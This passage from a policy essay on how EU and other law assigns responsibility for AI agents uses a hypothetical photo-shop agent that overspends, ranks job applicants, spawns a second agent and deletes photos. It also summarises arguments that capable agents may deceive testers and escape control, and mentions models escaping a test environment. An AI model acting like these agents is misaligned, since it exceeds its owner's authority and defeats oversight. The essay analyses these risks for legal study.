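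A user may not hear of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or does not know about it. Reed and colleagues add that some risks come from a combination of components and appear only when someone uses the finished system. A contract can help with confidentiality, but not with a risk that no supplier has discovered. Microsoft, which sells models and agents, funded this research. The conclusion does not obviously favour Microsoft, since Reed and colleagues want suppliers to share responsibility that now falls on users.

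Others disagree about where in the chain most of the responsibility belongs. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on a report by The Future Society, Staes-Polet argued that model makers bear particular responsibility because of their resources and expertise. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, puts more weight on deployers, observing that with agents, much of the risk shifts to choices about deployment. It also observes that agents don't fit neatly into the Act's rules for either high-risk systems or models.

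Gardhouse and colleagues divide responsibility sensibly. A model maker can stop a model from producing prohibited content more reliably than hundreds of agent makers can, each with its own filter. But the model maker cannot foresee risks that depend on a particular set of tools in a particular business, so someone has to keep managing those risks after deployment. In the case of the photos, the software company could probably have taken the cheapest precaution, since one recycle bin would have protected the customers of every shop.

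Compensation law deals with split knowledge fairly well. Under both the GDPR and the product liability directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any one of them. That company can recover a share from the others. The customer therefore doesn't have to work out how much the model maker and the software company each contributed, but she must still show that the company she sues is liable. The GDPR releases a company that proves it was in no way responsible, and a processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or went outside the controller's instructions.

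The AI Act has no equivalent of joint liability. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it gives individuals no right to sue, so preventing harm depends on each company carrying out the duties of its role. A company that lacks the information it needs may carry them out badly, and joint liability cannot correct that before harm occurs.

### When the shop becomes the provider

A deployer can take over the provider's role under the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online edition of the current text, this happens when a deployer or another third party does any of the following:

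- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of any other system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes on the full set of provider duties for that system, and the original provider ceases to be its provider.

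*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) tests these rules on invented cases. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one case, a retailer buys a system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to evaluate employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add a feature that analyses video. Schnurr thinks these changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

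Whether a customer that changes an agent becomes a provider depends partly on the vendor, because a change that the original assessment covered is not a substantial modification. Schnurr points out that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A vendor that defines it narrowly does less work but leaves more of its customers at risk of becoming providers.

Changing a system's purpose requires no technical work. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool that sends it CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the chat system is unchanged. Schnurr finds the outcome less clear if a company gives all its employees a general assistant and the HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would make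 many ordinary users providers.

Suppose the software company had consistently excluded recruitment from the purposes of the shop's agent. If the owner had told the agent to find her a temporary worker, she would have changed its purpose and become the provider. But on day 14 she asked only for sales. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a deliberate choice by the company using them.

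An authority would have no good option. If it treated the owner as the provider, a photo shop would need technical documentation, a risk management system and a conformity assessment for a use it never chose. If it did not, nobody would have the provider's high-risk duties for the ranking. Reed and colleagues' reasoning doesn't transfer easily to this case, because a controller can decide the means by delegating them, whereas under Article 25 someone must have modified the purpose that the provider set. Their reasoning would fit better from the day the owner found out. If she saw the ranking on day 15 and let the agent continue, the authority could fairly say that she had adopted the new purpose.

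The rules for models are less strict. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that when a company changes a model enough to become its provider, it has duties only for that change. A technology company that retrained a large model could therefore take on a smaller share of the original provider's duties than a shop that repurposed an agent.

### The duty to cooperate and its exception

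A deployer that becomes the provider needs information that only the original provider has. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one. The 2026 amendment spells out what this includes:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

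Like most other high-risk rules, these duties do not apply yet. They directly address the problem of split knowledge by requiring that information about weaknesses reach the company that now has to manage them. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a partial answer.

The main limit is an exception at the end of the paragraph, under which the original provider owes neither cooperation nor documents if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The exception has a reasonable purpose, since a company that sells an agent for managing stock should not have to help a customer that ignores its terms and uses the agent to grade exams.

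But the same exclusion also helps keep the agent out of the high-risk tier under the Commission's draft guidelines. If its documents stated the exclusion consistently, the software company could avoid the high-risk duties at the start and later avoid having to help anyone who acquired them. If the agent then moved into recruitment and an authority held the shop responsible as provider, the shop would have all the provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to learn about the agent's known failures, so it would have been better off with a supplier that had said nothing about high-risk uses.

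The Commission could soften this result through guidelines. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on responsibilities in the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission could use these to explain, for example, whether a general list of banned uses is clear enough for the exception to apply. It could not use them to remove the exception, which is part of the Act.

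### Suppliers of tools

Gardhouse and colleagues describe toolmakers as perhaps the hardest part of the problem. Tools determine much of what an agent can do, but a company that supplies a browser, an email account or a payment service is neither a model provider nor a system provider. The firm that rented a server to the shop's agent on day 20 had no duties under the AI Act, even if the agent used the server to score job applicants.

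The Act does reach some suppliers through contracts. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tool or service it uses or integrates. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment extended this requirement to AI models. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to allow penalties for breaches.

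This requirement has several gaps. It applies only to high-risk systems and exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. A small agent maker also has little power to negotiate with a global email provider. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these will produce enough cooperation.

Timing is a further difficulty, because the software company could not make a written agreement with firms it had never heard of when it built the agent. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, refers to tools and services that "are incorporated by the provider into the AI system". That describes the browser the software company built into the agent, but not the supplier account of day 8 or the server of day 20, which the agent found through the browser.

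Giving every such firm the duties of an AI provider would be excessive. An email service does much the same for an agent as for a person, and usually cannot tell which of them is writing. But some suppliers have more practical control than the companies the Act regulates. The card issuer, unlike the model maker, could have blocked the €3,200 order with a spending limit.

### The maker of the second agent

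Unusually, no person chose to do business with the second agent's maker. The shop's agent found the maker's product, accepted its terms and started it on the rented server.

The GDPR requires a controller to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and to have a contract with each one. If the second agent ran only on the rented server, the server firm was the processor and the agent's maker never handled the data. If the second agent sent CVs back to its maker, the maker was a processor as well. Either way, the shop needed a contract. The agent may have formed one by clicking "accept", since online services often include data protection terms. Reed and colleagues mention a United Nations model law on automated contracting that makes the user of such a system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended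 way. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it, and a valid contract would not prove that anyone had checked the processor's guarantees.

Under product liability law, the second agent is a separate product. If it had deleted the photos, the customer could have claimed against its maker by proving it was defective. But suppose the first agent had sent the instruction "clear old folders" and the second had carried it out literally. The second agent's maker would say its product followed its instructions, and the software company would say its product had deleted nothing. The customer could sue both, and a court could take into account that each maker should have expected its agent to work with others. She would still have to show that at least one of the agents was unsafe.

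How the AI Act applies to the second agent depends on what its maker said it was for. If the maker sold it only for editing images and consistently excluded recruitment, it would not be high-risk, even if the first agent used it to score applicants. If the first agent was high-risk, the software company needed a written agreement with the second agent's maker, but the company might not discover that for weeks.

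### Many contributors, with or without agents

Divided responsibility long predates AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues call it the "many-hands problem" and cite a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum on accountability in a computerised society. It also arises with AI systems that make no choices of their own. Schnurr imagines a hospital that connects four systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The vendor of the risk system releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then work less well, although nobody has changed it and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

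The input-output framing is partly to blame in the hospital case. The test for a substantial modification applies to each system separately, so an authority misses a risk that it would notice if it examined the four together. *Fashion ID* has a similar effect in data protection, because a company can be responsible for sending data without being responsible for what happens to it afterwards. Article 25 also depends on somebody having made a particular change, which is hard to identify when an agent moves gradually from sales into recruitment.

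Most of the difficulty of assigning responsibility would remain even if the law judged the agent's conduct over the whole month. A court that read every log from the photo shop would learn that the agent began to recruit on day 14, but it would also find that the model maker, the software company and the shop had each known only part of the danger. It would still have to decide which company should answer for the recruiting.

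Agents make this older problem worse because they add companies to the chain while they are working. The hospital chose its four vendors and could have required them to warn one another about updates. The software company and the second agent's maker could not have made such an arrangement before day 20 because neither knew the other was involved.

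## Proposals to regulate permissions, conduct and companies

Some lawyers recognise these difficulties but do not want new legal concepts. They argue that EU law already covers agents because it is technology-neutral, meaning that it regulates activities and their effects without naming a particular kind of software. In their view, companies mainly lack guidance and technical standards.

### The case that existing law is enough

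Nannini and colleagues give a practical version of this argument. They sort agents into nine types by use, such as customer service, recruitment and coding, and identify the laws that each type's actions trigger. Most agents share a similar design, so their legal position depends on the field they work in, what they do to the outside world and whose rights they affect. An agent that answers questions about orders must comply with the GDPR and the AI Act's transparency rules. If its work feeds into credit decisions, the Act's high-risk rules apply as well. If a coding agent's code goes into a product with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of such products, can apply.

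The advantages of this approach are that the law applies to each new activity an agent takes up, and nobody has to decide first whether the software is an "agent". Legislators who try to define agents may well pick the wrong feature, as Osmond and Jego found in their survey of existing definitions. The AI Act's high-risk duties also do not apply yet, so it is early to say that they have failed.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, also want to regulate agents as AI systems under the existing Act. They considered a new legal category for "base agents" that many companies might build on, such as a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world. That agent fits none of the Act's high-risk uses, and its developer could deal with its risks more efficiently than each customer could. But most of the risk comes from the underlying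 model, which the Act already regulates, and new duties would burden the many small firms that build agents on other companies' models. Security and liability law cover part of the remaining risk. Hacker and Holweg therefore saw "no major urgency" for reform in April 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

Existing law covered three of the five events in the photo shop. The GDPR applied to the order histories and the ranking of applicants, and product liability law applied to the deleted photos. The owner could have received guidance to make the agent stop before each new use of personal data. This would have added little burden, because she already had the duty and only needed to know how to carry it out.

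But guidance cannot create duties that the law does not contain. Under the three regimes, it could not have required anyone to check the €3,200 order or the rented server. Gardhouse and colleagues add that regulators who check only intermittently are poorly equipped to oversee agents or intervene in what they do. Guidance has also been slow. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May cover them only briefly. Hacker and Holweg themselves make six proposals, some of which would need legislation, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much to add.

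### Permissions

Osmond and Jego want the law to focus on the instructions, tool permissions, isolation measures and surrounding code that determine what an agent can do. Such a rule regulates the permission itself, regardless of the provider's declared purpose.

Hacker and Holweg propose that a contract made by an agent should normally bind the business using the agent, even if no person has looked at the contract. Private limits on the agent's authority would not affect the other party unless it knew, or should have known, about them. A business could disclose these limits through an "authority traffic light", which would combine a standard colour code for people with a machine-readable certificate for other software.

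The proposal's example is a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable because its website chatbot had given misleading information about bereavement fares. With a traffic light, the chatbot could have signalled that it had authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, so any discount it promised would have been void.

Hacker and Holweg would also list transactions that no AI agent may conclude, or that need stronger safeguards. These might include selling core assets, changing a company's structure, or making commitments above a set value, such as €1 million. German law already restricts human agents in a similar way, since a general commercial agent has no authority to sell the principal's land.

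The statutory list would not have helped the photo shop, whose agent spent far less than €1 million. Under the traffic light, the €3,200 order would not have bound the shop if the owner had chosen a grade that allowed orders of up to €500 and the supplier's system could read it. The same limit could have covered the server rental. But the owner chooses the grade, and an owner who gives an agent a card with €5,000 on it may well choose a grade with a high limit. The traffic light also applies only to dealings with another party, so it would not have affected the order histories, the ranking or the photos.

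A legislature could extend the grading to other actions. Reading a file might need no approval, while assessing a person or permanently deleting data would always need it. The agent would then have had to ask for approval before ranking the applicants or deleting the photos, but it could still have read the order histories, which it needed for reprints. Spain's "rule of 2" takes a similar approach by restricting combinations of capabilities.

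Requiring approval causes delay, and it works only if people pay attention. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may eventually stop exercising independent judgement. An owner who received forty requests a day would probably approve most of them without reading them. Grading actions one at a time also does little about harm that builds up through many permitted actions.

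Permissions are more promising for agents that start other agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority, so that outsiders can check whether and on what conditions an agent may act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) extends this to agents started by other agents. Each new agent would receive a credential derived from its parent agent's, and could not exceed a set ceiling. Revoking one agent's authority would also revoke the authority of every agent further down the chain. If the photo shop's owner had stopped her agent on day 21, the second agent would have lost its authority too. But this would have required the server firm and the second agent's maker to recognise the same credentials, and neither had ever dealt with her.

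Singapore has published advice that starts from similar ideas. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry press release of 22 January, describes the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework begins with assessing and limiting an agent's risks, and also covers human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a revision in May added case studies and addressed multi-agent systems, agents from other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

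An owner who followed the framework would probably have given the agent a smaller budget and required approval for deletions. These steps would have taken a few hours and could have prevented the events of days 8 and 26. But CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide, and the owners who most need it are unlikely to read it.

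### Consumer law and purchases by agents

CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which summarises a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, explains that EU consumer law is hard to apply to purchases made by AI agents because its rules assume a human buyer. For instance, a consumer must explicitly acknowledge that an order creates an obligation to pay, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for her. Other rules assume that she is looking at a screen, but an agent that connects directly to a shop's software does not need one. The law also protects consumers from manipulative web design but gives no equivalent protection to the agents that shop for them.

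Busch recommends first settling whether agents' contracts are valid, and then moving to "compliance by protocol". Under this approach, companies would build consumer information, consent and means of redress into the technical protocols through which agents and shops trade. A purchase that lacked the required consent would not go through. This could make compliance cheap for a small shop that used a ready-made protocol. However, the companies that wrote the protocols would gain considerable influence over how the law worked in practice. Busch also wants lighter rules for agents that ask the consumer to confirm every step.

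None of this would have helped the photo shop's owner, because she bought her stock as a business. Busch hopes that the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act will deal with agents. He accepts that early rules might misjudge the technology, but thinks it is riskier to wait until harmful practices are established, as the EU did with online platforms.

### Making agents visible

Permissions work best when someone has anticipated the problem. Other proposals would give people information about what agents are doing, so that they can intervene or trace the cause of harm afterwards. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three such measures. Identifiers would let a bank, website or other agent recognise that it was dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps whose agent it was. Real-time monitoring would flag or block some actions as they happened. Activity logs would provide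 a record for later investigation.

Chan and colleagues' most useful suggestion for the photo shop is to monitor an agent's growing influence. The company running the agent could flag unusually large payments, heavy use of computing power or a large number of helpers, then pause the agent until the user approved, much as banks do when they suspect fraud. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that gaining influence may do no harm in itself, but it makes any later failure more serious. The AI Act's high-risk duties include no such trigger.

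Such a monitor should easily have flagged the order on day 8, which used 64% of the agent's budget. With a sensible threshold, it might also have caught the rented server and second agent on day 20. Each pause would have delayed the shop by a few hours if the owner was busy. The monitor would probably not have flagged the agent's use of the order histories, because it looks normal for an agent to read its own shop's files. It might also have missed the ranking and the deletion, although the logs would have helped to explain them later.

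Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, go beyond monitoring to consider shared technical systems outside the agents. They compare these systems to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer in a different way from driver training. Certificates could vouch for an agent's properties, and an agent's ID could link its helpers' actions back to it, which existing login tokens cannot do. A rollback system could undo some mistakes and might have restored the photo shop's deleted photos.

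A rollback system helps the first company that installs it, but an ID is of little use until other companies recognise it. Certificates can be misleading. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy practices but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

Companies that provide tools could enforce visibility by refusing agents without identifiers. This would involve suppliers of payment services and servers, most of which have no duties under the AI Act. But an agent could get around the check by using a website as a person would. If suppliers accepted only agents from a few certified companies, they would strengthen those companies' hold on the market.

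The biggest drawback of collecting information about agents is the loss of privacy. As agents take over more of people's work, information about an agent reveals more about its user. A month of logs from the photo shop would include customers' emails and the applications of 60 people who had no say in the logging. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore recommends collecting more data only where the risk is greater and limiting who can see it. The paper does not call for immediate adoption, and it adds that visibility is not enough if the people harmed have no power to intervene.

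### Judging an agent's conduct like an employee's

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others with some discretion. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the common law of agency and economic research on delegation to AI. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open how far the agent's authority extends, when it should report back, and whether it may delegate work to others. Agency law addresses these questions for people through rules on authority, information, loyalty and delegation.

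An AI agent does not fit these rules exactly, since a human agent has to consent to the relationship and can be sued for breaching it. The law could still use those rules to judge the people behind an AI agent by what it does, as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, so where liability depends on intention, people could escape it by acting through software. Ayres and Balkin would hold those who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability.

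Employment law offers a stricter model. An employer is generally liable for wrongs staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. A court that applied this rule to the photo shop would ask whether a competent assistant would have deleted photos a customer had asked the shop to keep. The owner could not avoid liability by showing that she had not foreseen the deletion.

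This approach makes the agent's conduct the unit of judgement, which can span many steps. It would work well for the household agent that cut bills and flooded the house, because a competent housekeeper would have noticed the danger its steps created together.

Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators use a similar standard, under which an AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. People who do the work could give evidence about what performance to expect. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already compares self-driving vehicles with "careful and competent human drivers". The standard is harder to apply where no person does comparable work, such as when an agent negotiates with hundreds of suppliers at once.

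In the photo shop, this approach would cover the deletion and any unlawful discrimination in the ranking. It would not recover the €3,200, because the owner who lost the money was also the person responsible for the agent, and the agent had no money to repay her. It could also be hard on small firms, because the owner would pay for failures in software she could not inspect, unless her contract or insurance covered them.

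Kolt himself doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. Pay and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit influence people but may have little effect on software, and an agent may act too quickly for its principal to monitor. An earlier version, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), notes as one advantage of AI agents that developers can make them record their activities automatically. Kolt concludes that agency law needs support from new technical and legal infrastructure.

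Desai and Riedl (2026) object to applying rules made for humans to software. They use agency law to identify problems but look to computer science for solutions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises their argument that the infrastructure connecting agents to developers already constrains agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. This argument is persuasive when the software makes an action impossible, but it is less reassuring after OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, even though some safeguards were off. Engineering also does not settle who should pay when a safeguard fails.

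### California, New York and the companies that train models

California and New York have chosen to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

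These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

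The Californian law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the models they use internally and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. Because this duty falls on the company, the law avoids much of the AI Act's uncertainty about unreleased models such as OpenAI's prototype.

Both laws let companies decide much of the content, as the EU's voluntary Code of Practice does. They also focus on very large harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion would not have qualified on that ground.

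Neither law would have covered any of the five events in the photo shop, but they also would not have burdened the shop. The software company that sold it the agent would have faced a burden only if it was very large.

### Live supervision and duties for suppliers

Reed and colleagues expect reviews after the event to become ineffective for managing agents' risks. They want reviewers to have access to logs, test results and documentation while a system is running, and perhaps the power to suspend it. Agents work too fast for people alone to supervise them, so supervision would also need AI. The Mills Review, a 2026 study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the regulator develop an AI system for supervising agents. It could detect patterns that no single firm would notice, such as an update to one model affecting many banks.

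For suppliers, Reed and colleagues draw on existing financial regulation. A British financial firm that outsources a service must ensure that its supplier discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to relevant data and premises. Large suppliers have responded by offering special terms for financial firms. Since 2025 the Treasury has also been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the system. Designated suppliers face annual self-assessments, scenario tests and reviews. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model makers to become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on their models.

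They acknowledge that a regulator may lack the expertise to interpret what it receives, and that foreign governments may object when the regulator extends its rules to their companies. A model maker could also face overlapping and contradictory demands from dozens of countries.

The approach is also hard to apply to a photo shop, which has no specialist regulator and far less bargaining power than a bank. A live feed might have revealed the large order and the second agent, but it would also have given the state customers' emails and job applications, which seems out of proportion to the risk. Duties on suppliers would intrude much less on privacy. Requiring the model maker to disclose known failures might have prompted the software company to add a recycle bin before day 26.

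Hacker and Holweg propose more modest supervision for high-risk uses. The law or official guidance would set minimum intervals between human reviews of an agent and require a record of each one. Suppose the photo shop's owner had to review the agent every seven days. She would have learned about the order histories on day 7 and the €3,200 order on day 14, perhaps too late to cancel it. She might also have seen the ranking on day 14, and would have found the second agent on day 21, one day after it started. By the review on day 28, the photos would have been gone for two days. Daily reviews would have caught more but used up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

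### Limits on building some agents

The most restrictive proposal would prevent companies from building certain agents. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell consider agents that could plan over long periods far more effectively than people. An agent that seeks to maximise a reward has a reason to stop people from withholding that reward. A sufficiently capable agent might deceive them or take control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive.

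They do not think testing can solve this problem. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to escape control. A test that gave it such an opportunity would be dangerous. They therefore conclude that governments should bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

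This approach regulates what an agent is capable of, and it applies before anyone builds the agent. If the argument about testing is right, rules that rely on assessments, logs or incident reports would come too late for such an agent. But the limit would be hard to set, because companies want agents that can handle longer projects, and a model that is safe in one piece of software might plan much further ahead in another. Governments would also have to enforce the limit across borders, since a company could otherwise move its training abroad.

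The photo shop's agent planned a month of sales, but it was far from outperforming people at long-term planning, so the limit would have left it legal and prevented none of the five events. The limit would have placed no direct burden on the shop, though the shop might have lost access to more capable agents in the future. A government that adopted the limit would still need other rules for the agents it allowed.
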